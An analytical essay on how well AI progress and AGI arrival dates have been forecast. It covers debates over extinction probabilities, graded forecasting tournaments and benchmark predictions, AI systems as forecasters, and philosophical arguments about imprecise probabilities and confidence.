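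Numbers also make inconsistencies easier to notice, as Hickman's example for AI shows, though perhaps not in the way she intended. She imagines a skeptic who puts extinction at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. After such an attack, the skeptic moves to one in a thousand. That move is too large under Bayes' rule. Even if extinction could only follow such an attack, the new probability would be one in a million divided by 1%, or one in 10,000. To reach one in a thousand, the skeptic would have had to start with a higher probability of extinction or a lower probability of the attack. If the skeptic had said only "negligible" before the attack and "worrying" after it, nobody could have noticed the inconsistency.

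People can misunderstand one another even when they state probabilities as numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that term only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

### Uncertainty in both directions

One commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* asked whether uncertainty doesn't count against both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can estimate the risk, but also that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Their claim about restrictions is also a forecast, and it has no better reference class than the forecasts they reject. If people learned from an excellent source that aliens would arrive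 in twenty years, they would have no base rate or theory for predicting what the aliens would do, but few would conclude that governments should carry on as before.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a better answer when they advise governments to choose policies that help across a wide range of risk levels, including a negligible one. The commenter wanted to add that such policies should also help if the risk is high. The advice would then no longer favor either side, but it would also rule out fewer options than Narayanan and Kapoor might like.

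Another commenter pointed out that the probability depends on what people do about the danger. Scientists can calculate the risk from an asteroid as if nobody would try to deflect it, and the risk from emissions as if nobody would cut them. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their products more controllable to sell them. The commenter thought this made the approach useless. Forecasters could instead estimate the risk under a stated policy, but this is difficult because governments would be most likely to restrict AI once it looked dangerous. Catastrophe could therefore be more common in worlds with restrictions even if the restrictions worked.

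In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander uses elections to illustrate the same problem. A party may win because the economy is already bad, which makes its victory look harmful. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position with one thing changed, to study whether AI forecasters can separate cause from coincidence. Nobody can replay the history of AI, so success in the game would be indirect evidence at best.

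### What Narayanan and Kapoor said later

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument and extended it to the policy effects that a cost-benefit analysis also requires. Officials don't know the probability of catastrophe, and they often don't know whether a policy would raise or lower it. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might keep it away from terrorists, but it would also concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to the same flaws. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from many kinds of shocks. Their examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

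Most of these measures would be useful whether the risk is high or low, but promoting open releases is an exception. Narayanan and Kapoor say that open releases help if AI develops like earlier technologies but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still recommend promoting them cautiously, which fails their own test that a policy should be at least harmless if the assumptions behind it are wrong. To recommend this, they must think an uncontrollable superintelligence is unlikely enough to justify the risk, and that is a judgment about probability even though they give no number.

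Their more recent work also relies on past cases. Klein introduced *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show, by summarizing their view as that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for those to serve as a road map. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative but still expect human and organizational change to set the pace. They are founding a research organization to gather evidence on this and on whether AI will come to improve itself. Relying on past cases doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier position, because they had always allowed qualitative lessons from history. Still, someone who expects slow change because electricity spread slowly is using a reference class, and a critic can ask how much weight it deserves.

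### From extinction to the arrival of AGI

The case against extinction probabilities is much weaker when applied to the arrival of AGI. People would normally be around afterwards to score the forecasts, and many forecasts concern the next few years, so some will resolve soon. The probabilities are also rarely tiny, which makes errors easier to find. If a forecaster gives 30% to each of nine independent milestones and none arrives on time, that counts against the forecaster at the 5% level (0.7⁹ is about 0.04). With forecasts of 1%, it would take 299 independent events, none of which happened, to reach the same level.

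Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones for much the same reasons. They say that past success in predicting when AI will reach milestones is evidence of future success, and that policies with lower stakes, such as preparing for economic disruption, need less justification. Their concern with AGI forecasts is how AGI is defined. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of parity between human and machine intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by scores on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

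Narayanan and Kapoor would probably not count AGI itself as a milestone, since their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) links to an earlier essay of theirs called *AGI is not a milestone*. But forecasters can do more about a vague target than about a lack of evidence. They can choose a definition that covers real work, though this makes the question slower and more expensive to resolve.

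Their objection about the lack of a theory still applies to AGI. Skill at predicting benchmarks also may not carry over to predicting AGI, although benchmarks and AGI have far more in common than elections and alien landings do.

An estimate of extinction from AGI combines the chance that AGI arrives with the chance that it then causes extinction. In a 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median answer for the period up to 2100 was 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The date of AGI therefore matters, but people disagree more about its consequences. Suppose everyone agrees on a 50% chance of AGI by 2035, but their estimates of the chance that AGI then causes extinction range from 0.1% to 20%. The combined risk ranges from 0.05% to 10%, a factor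 of 200. Raising the chance of AGI from 50% to 80% would multiply each of these figures by only 1.6. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against estimates of what follows AGI, and a person who accepts it there can still defend a probability for when AGI will arrive.

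## How have forecasts about AI turned out so far?

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and enough of those dates have passed to show that the early optimists were wrong. Forecasters have also answered many questions about nearer milestones, such as benchmark scores and company revenue. Their errors on benchmarks have mostly been underestimates of how fast AI would improve. Both patterns depend partly on which forecasts anyone could score at the time.

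### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had found the predictions by searching the literature back to 1950. Armstrong converted each one to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the median answer of a survey. A survey of many researchers therefore counted no more than one journalist's guess.

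The dates that Armstrong and Sotala collected for human-level AI were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody could tell experts' predictions from laypeople's or from past failures. They rejected the popular explanation that researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

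The comparison between experts and laypeople was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to a spreadsheet column that recorded how people had reached their predictions. The label "expert authority" meant roughly that a prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgment, but Armstrong and Sotala apparently took it to mean that the person was an expert. An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert. Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

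| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look different, although Armstrong warned that the data are very sparse. AGI researchers expected AI soonest, but perhaps only because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, AI Impacts names this as one source of bias towards early dates. Another is that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

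The failed predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2050 could not be among the failures, however wrong it may prove, so all 15 failures were bound to have given dates that were too early. Their resemblance to later predictions suggests that people in every decade like to say "about twenty years", but it doesn't show how far away AI was at the time.

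### Questions with deadlines

Forecasting tournaments fix the questions and deadlines in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient failures later. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with cash prizes for accuracy. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the forecasts on the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023. Forecasters showed no overall bias, but they underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers.

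Some of the overestimates have little to do with AI. Several questions about computing power concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers published in six months depends on conference deadlines. About 70% of the forecasts did better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. The forecasts averaged 0.70 on a version of the logarithmic score where higher is better and an even spread scores zero, compared with 2.17 for similar questions across Metaculus. So either the AI questions were harder than usual, or forecasters worked on them less carefully.

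The Forecasting Research Institute found a larger bias in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it had organized. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and four of those 38 measured what AI could do. The table shows the average probabilities that participants had given to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
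| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The four outcomes weren't independent, because the same progress in language models contributed to all of them, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. Even if the four always happened together, the chance of all four could not exceed the smallest figure in each column, 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters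 more so.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median forecast greatly improved accuracy. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

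### A year of benchmark scores

Predicting no change is a poor guide to AI benchmarks, though it may work well for nuclear weapons. Around the beginning of 2025, the AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's progress by the end of the year. Its 421 respondents came mostly through social media and a newsletter. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, so as a group they expected unusually fast AI progress. The table gives the median forecasts and results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The table's starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3, whose results came out while the survey was open.

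| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

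On all five benchmarks, the median forecast was closer to the result than the starting score was. The margin was smallest for SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast was 7 points too high and the starting score 9 points too low. Forecasters missed Cybench by 20 points, partly because some didn't extrapolate the existing scores. Others thought companies would avoid reporting results that made their models look dangerous.

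The same people did worse on other questions. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge skill.

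The AI Digest and the AI Futures Project helped write this analysis, and AI Futures Project staff had also taken part in the survey. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of them came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. These are good results, but staff could choose whether to be named, so any who did badly may be missing. The benchmark scores are public, which leaves less room for bias in the grading than in the choice of questions. About half of the questions were about automating AI research, a central theme of the AI Futures Project's own *AI 2027*.

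### The expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying computer scientists, economists and other specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel, known as LEAP, which also surveys superforecasters and the public. Todd, who writes about AI and is on the panel, compared forecasts on five of its questions with outcomes in October 2026.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
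|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most: 4% | 5.7% |
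| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

All five outcomes were higher than the forecasts in the table. On FrontierMath, the AI Digest's respondents had correctly expected a score of about 40% by the end of 2025. Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, with several more months of evidence, and most of the panel still expected less than 32%, even for a year later. This suggests that the people who follow AI benchmarks most closely predicted them better, although they had also volunteered for a survey on the subject.

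Todd's scoring has the opposite defect to the list of failed predictions from 2012. Four of the five questions had deadlines at the end of 2026, but he scored them in October, when AI could already have passed a forecast but no forecast could yet have proved too high. The benchmark misses will stand because a record score can't fall, but counting early makes forecasters seem to underestimate progress more consistently than a complete count might. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion may still prove too high. He also chose the questions and graded his own forecasts, reporting that three of the five fell within his stated ranges and the other two were too low.

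Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that an increase from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 12% after two more years, while doubling the score every six months gives 64%.

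A forecaster who extends a trend therefore has to choose which years to fit and whether to add a fixed amount each year or multiply by a fixed factor. Those choices can matter more than the decision to use a trend at all.

### The mathematics forecasts

Forecasters were furthest off on mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. Bazir reports in *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* that LEAP's experts later gave a 20% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave only 5% for that year. According to Todd, AI seems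 to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, though formal validation could take several years.

Events with a 5% chance do happen, so no single miss refutes a forecast. But these forecasters all erred in the same direction, even though they had different evidence and answered at different times. Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala had drawn a similar line in 2012 between progress by "grind", which people predict fairly well, and progress by insight, which they don't. In mathematics, rising scores on solved problems were a better guide to progress than the supposed barrier. This may not hold in fields where answers are harder to check reliably.

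### Bold predictions

Some famous predictions failed because they were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of what it considers the loudest. By September 2026 it had settled five and counted one as correct, the gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete
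- a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code in 2025
- Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- a forecast by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

Todd is kinder to company leaders, who he thinks were only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. He thinks a reader who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well. The two verdicts are compatible because Todd considers how late a prediction came true, while the website counts even one that was four months late as a miss. Five predictions chosen for their prominence also can't show how accurate company leaders usually are.

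When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*, they found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025, so a change predicted to take 12 months would take about 18. By July 2026, their preliminary estimate of the pace was 75%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%.

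The 65% figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results. They averaged across categories of prediction, but counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For the length of coding tasks, progress was at 104% of the pace in a central run of their model, but only 66% of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error. They disclose these alternatives and publish their grades in a spreadsheet, so others can redo the calculation.

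Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or total employment by 2026. Forecasting no change works well here because national economies change slowly. But these correct forecasts aren't evidence that AGI will arrive late, since Todd made the same forecast while arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

Political forecasts have a worse record than technical ones. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the story's technical predictions were mostly correct, including chatbots that write notes to themselves while reasoning and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. Most of the story's political and cultural predictions were wrong. Nardo credits the technical successes largely to taking steady trends seriously even when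 they pointed to outcomes that sounded like science fiction, and doubts that the same method works for politics.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests them on questions generated from data such as share prices and on questions taken from prediction markets. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

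Extrapolating a trend predicted AI's progress on ForecastBench better than most people did. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 Brier points, about a year of AI progress, and projected that AI would draw level in November 2026. When LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters on the benchmark, the median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Those answers could still prove right, because beating superforecasters is harder than drawing level with them.

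Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human results come from a single exercise in 2024. The AI systems answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and it accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Dominus (2026) points out in *The copier line* that entrants receive the current market price with each market question, and that none of the forecasters tested, human or AI, reliably beat that price. A good score on these questions may therefore partly reflect the judgment of the people trading in the market.

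Metaculus avoids the old baseline by giving professional forecasters and AI systems the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the professionals ranked above every individual bot. The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he considers them close. He works with a company that builds such systems.

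Alexander lists three kinds of question to which this success may not carry over. Conditional questions ask what will happen if something else does, and about a year before he wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these. Causal questions ask what difference an action would make. The third kind is about AI progress itself, and AI forecasters, like people, have expected it to be slower than it was. Asking an AI instead of a person would not have prevented the 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem.

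Forecasting AGI can involve causal questions about AI progress under conditions that may never occur. For example, a government may want to know whether a limit on computing power would delay AGI. An AI system's success at forecasting elections and share prices is only indirect evidence that it could answer such a question.

### Do better forecasters expect AGI sooner?

The accuracy of benchmark forecasts so far gives little reason to put extra weight on the AGI dates of people who expect it soon. In the AI Digest survey, which allows a rough check, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but Epoch AI found that the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be luck. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with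 participants' estimates of long-run risks.

One reason is that people who expect similar benchmark scores can disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Someone with Erdil's view may expect scores to rise quickly but consider them a poor measure of progress towards AGI, so faster gains than expected give them little reason to change their forecast. Someone who expected AGI late because they thought scores would rise slowly has a much better reason to change theirs.

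The record therefore supports correcting benchmark forecasts, but not subtracting a fixed number of years from every AGI date. The tournament also asked whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which will test AGI forecasts more directly. Domain experts gave a 9% chance that he will, and superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 (0.99 ÷ 0.91).

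## How precise can an AGI estimate be, and what can it be used for?

By December 2026, forecasters had published dates for AGI and similar milestones ranging from 2027 to 2116. Their past accuracy helps little in choosing among these dates, and the forecasters were not all answering the same question. The table lists the main estimates, including July 2026 figures from Metaculus.

| Forecasters | Answered | Milestone | Estimate |
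|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | By July 2026 | First "weakly general" AI | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus | By July 2026 | First general AI | Median November 2030 |
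| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Most of its panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | Most of its panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

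### Why the dates differ

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things that people may mean by AI "timelines", and one person could consistently give a different date for each. They may mean the time until an AI has certain abilities, until it affects the physical world, until AI runs AI research without people, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, until AI is visibly in charge, or until everyone is dead.

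Metaculus forecasters put the less demanding of the two milestones 38 months before the other, which gives an idea of how much the target matters. The more demanding question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, requires a single system to meet several criteria. One is to pass as human in a two-hour conversation in text, images and audio with judges who ask difficult questions to find out whether they are talking to a person. An AI could outperform accountants at accounting and still fail because it was bad at imitating a person. The Metaculus date could therefore fall before or after the date when AI can do most jobs.

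The 69-year gap between the 2023 survey's dates for tasks and occupations suggests that wording can matter even when two targets are nearly identical. A machine that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later. Sarma and colleagues note that both dates moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, by 13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations, so the wording affected the size of the change but not its direction.

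Estimates also depend on how people are asked to answer. In research that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. This is a smaller problem for AGI, because people find tiny probabilities especially hard to express and few forecasters give AGI a tiny probability.

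The institute has also had to correct how it reported one of its own questions. In the first round of LEAP, its expert panel, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress, which the institute initially presented as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen.

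Critics, including titotal, pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. An expert who thought that explosive progress had a 51% chance of happening, and that everyone would recognize it if it did, wouldn't know whether to answer 51% or 100%. In December 2025 the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

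Critics also complained that respondents couldn't choose anything slower than the slow scenario, which was itself ambitious. It had AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. A co-author of the report replied that "best matching" covered slower outcomes, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Within months of this exchange, AI reached a 50% success rate on METR programming tasks that take a person more than eight hours. That part of the scenario was therefore less ambitious than the critics thought, although benchmark tasks are tidier than freelance jobs.

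The AGI question in the 2026 round avoids the mistake about votes, because respondents gave a probability that more than half of the panel will agree. But the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement describes the milestone in two ways. The question sets the threshold at the 90th percentile professional, while a footnote refers to top human performance. A reader who saw only the footnote would think that 2050 was the date for a harder milestone.

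Forecasters still disagree somewhat even when the target is fixed. The same panel forecast when an AI would achieve 80% success on METR's software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The best AI at the start of the survey had a time horizon of 1.5 hours, so reaching eight hours would take 2.4 doublings. A few weeks earlier, in the AI Futures Project's update, Lifland had estimated that time horizons were doubling every four and a half months. At that rate, AI would reach eight hours by about March 2027. The experts' median date implies a doubling time of at least 18 months.

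The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. They expected a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Progress would then have to slow abruptly for the horizon to take until 2030 to reach eight hours. Some experts may expect that, and the medians of two questions need not be consistent, as one person's answers should be. But few of them may have done the arithmetic. METR reported an AI with a horizon of 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

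Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project's forecasters disagree much less. They considered the same evidence in the same month and forecast when AI could replace a company's human AI researchers. The project's forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027, and Mowshowitz gives it a somewhat less than 50% chance. If one side means 60% and the other 45%, the outcome will hardly show who was right, because neither outcome would surprise either side.

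### How far the estimates move

A forecaster's revisions are a rough guide to how precise the forecast was. In February 2025, the median date for general AI on Metaculus was April 2030. By the end of October it was June 2033, according to a related question page by Anthony (2020), and by July 2026 it was back to November 2030. The first and last dates differ by only seven months, although the median moved by about three years in between.

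The temporary shift in the estimate was well within the forecasters' stated uncertainty. In February 2025, their middle 50% range for the arrival of AGI ran from October 2026 to April 2038. Quoting a date to the month without that range gives a false impression of precision.

The *AI 2027* forecasters have changed their dates about as much. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) put Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder at 2027, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039. A month later, a revised version of the method gave 2029, with an interval from 2026 to 2052. Sarma and colleagues report that in late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. By November 2026, the group again expected the decisive events in 2027.

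The methods in the group's November update give median dates between February 2027 and mid-2028 for an AI that can replace human AI researchers. Most of them extrapolate the same recent acceleration at Anthropic, so those methods would be wrong together if the acceleration turned out to be temporary. The range of less than a year and a half may therefore make the estimate look more precise than it is.

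### What an average hides

Forecasters who use several models have to decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model gives a 3% chance of AGI by 2030 and another gives 90%. A forecaster who puts a weight of 0.1 on the second model gets about 12% (0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 90%), while one who puts a weight of 0.5 on it gets about 47%. These estimates differ only because of the weight, which neither model supplies and which a reader can't work out from the final estimate alone.

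The average also doesn't show how quickly the estimate could change. Suppose a result next year had an 80% chance under the fast model and a 20% chance under the slow one. By Bayes' rule, the weight on the fast model rises from 0.1 to 0.31. If the models' own figures stay the same, the estimate jumps from 12% to 30%. Someone who reached 12% from a single well-tested model might have no reason to change it after the same result.

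Publishing the models and weights would reveal most of this, but forecasters would still need to justify the weights. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) acknowledges that its forecasters' overall views are only partly based on their model and also depend on intuition. They argue that people's intuitions generally become more accurate as they learn more facts and consider more arguments. That is plausible, but it gives an outsider no way to choose between two well-informed people whose intuitions differ.

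### Does the evidence support a number at all?

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate or measure a probability, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst but knows roughly how many will, and can count the breakages as an ordinary cost. Someone who starts an unusual business has no record of similar cases to work from. The arrival of AGI is a case of uncertainty in Knight's sense.

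John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that some probabilities have no numerical value, and that people can't always say which of two is greater. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, there may be no answer to whether rain is more likely than not. In a 1937 article, he gave more examples of things nobody can calculate, including the price of copper twenty years ahead and when a new invention will become obsolete. "We simply do not know," he wrote. But he added that people have to act anyway, and then behave as if they had done a calculation.

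The main objection to Knight and Keynes rests on this concession. A minister who would spend $1 billion, but not $100 billion, to prepare in case AGI arrives by 2030 has implicitly put limits on how likely that is. The minister makes this judgment even without stating a number, as do planners who build the sea wall for one emissions scenario.

Philosophers disagree about whether a credence should be a single number. James Joyce's *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010) defends using a set of probabilities when the evidence is thin. The set is like a committee whose members each have a precise opinion, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. If the members' probabilities for AGI by 2035 range from 10% to 80%, the person has no view on whether AGI by then is more likely than not, and choosing 45% would imply knowledge the person doesn't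 have.

Adam Elga argues against imprecise probabilities in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), using a pair of bets. Applied to AGI, the first bet wins $15 if AGI doesn't arrive by 2035 and loses $10 if it does. The second wins $15 if AGI arrives by then and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5.

The first bet loses $5 on average if the probability is 80%, and the second loses $7.50 on average if it is 10%. A person whose range runs from 10% to 80% could therefore decline both bets, one after the other, and miss the guaranteed $5 from taking both. A person with a single probability would never decline both, because the first bet is favorable below 60% and the second is favorable above 40%.

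Defenders of ranges can reply that the person should consider the two bets together and accept both. Elga answers that once the first bet has passed, only the second remains, and the person's credence gives no reason to take it. His argument shows that people with imprecise credences need an extra rule for making choices. It doesn't answer the main objection to sharp credences, which is that thin evidence doesn't support 45% over 40% or 50%.

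Another problem with very wide ranges is that strong evidence may hardly narrow them. Suppose a cautious person allows any probability from 0.01% to 99.99% that AGI is coming soon, and then sees evidence 100 times more likely if it is than if it isn't. The range becomes roughly 1% to 100%, so the person has learned almost nothing that could guide a decision. If the range had started at 10% to 50%, the same evidence would have moved it to between 92% and 99%. A useful range has to exclude extreme values, and deciding which ones to exclude is as much a judgment as choosing a single number.

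### Probability and confidence

A forecaster can also keep the single number and state separately how well supported it is. In 2011 American officials disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%, and President Obama summed them up as fifty-fifty. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser discuss the case in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015) and argue that people should keep probability and confidence separate. Disagreement among advisers may be a reason for low confidence in an estimate, but it doesn't make the probability 50%.

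In later work, Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish three parts of confidence: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions range, and how much new information could change the estimate. The IPCC also separates probability from confidence. It uses words such as "likely" for probabilities, and rates confidence from very low to very high based on the quality of the evidence and the agreement between studies.

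A forecaster using this style might give AGI a 50% chance by 2035, with low confidence. They could add that reasonable estimates run from 10% to 80% and that a year of new results could easily move the figure by 20 points. A government could then see that it might be worth waiting a year before making an irreversible decision, which it couldn't tell from the 50% alone.

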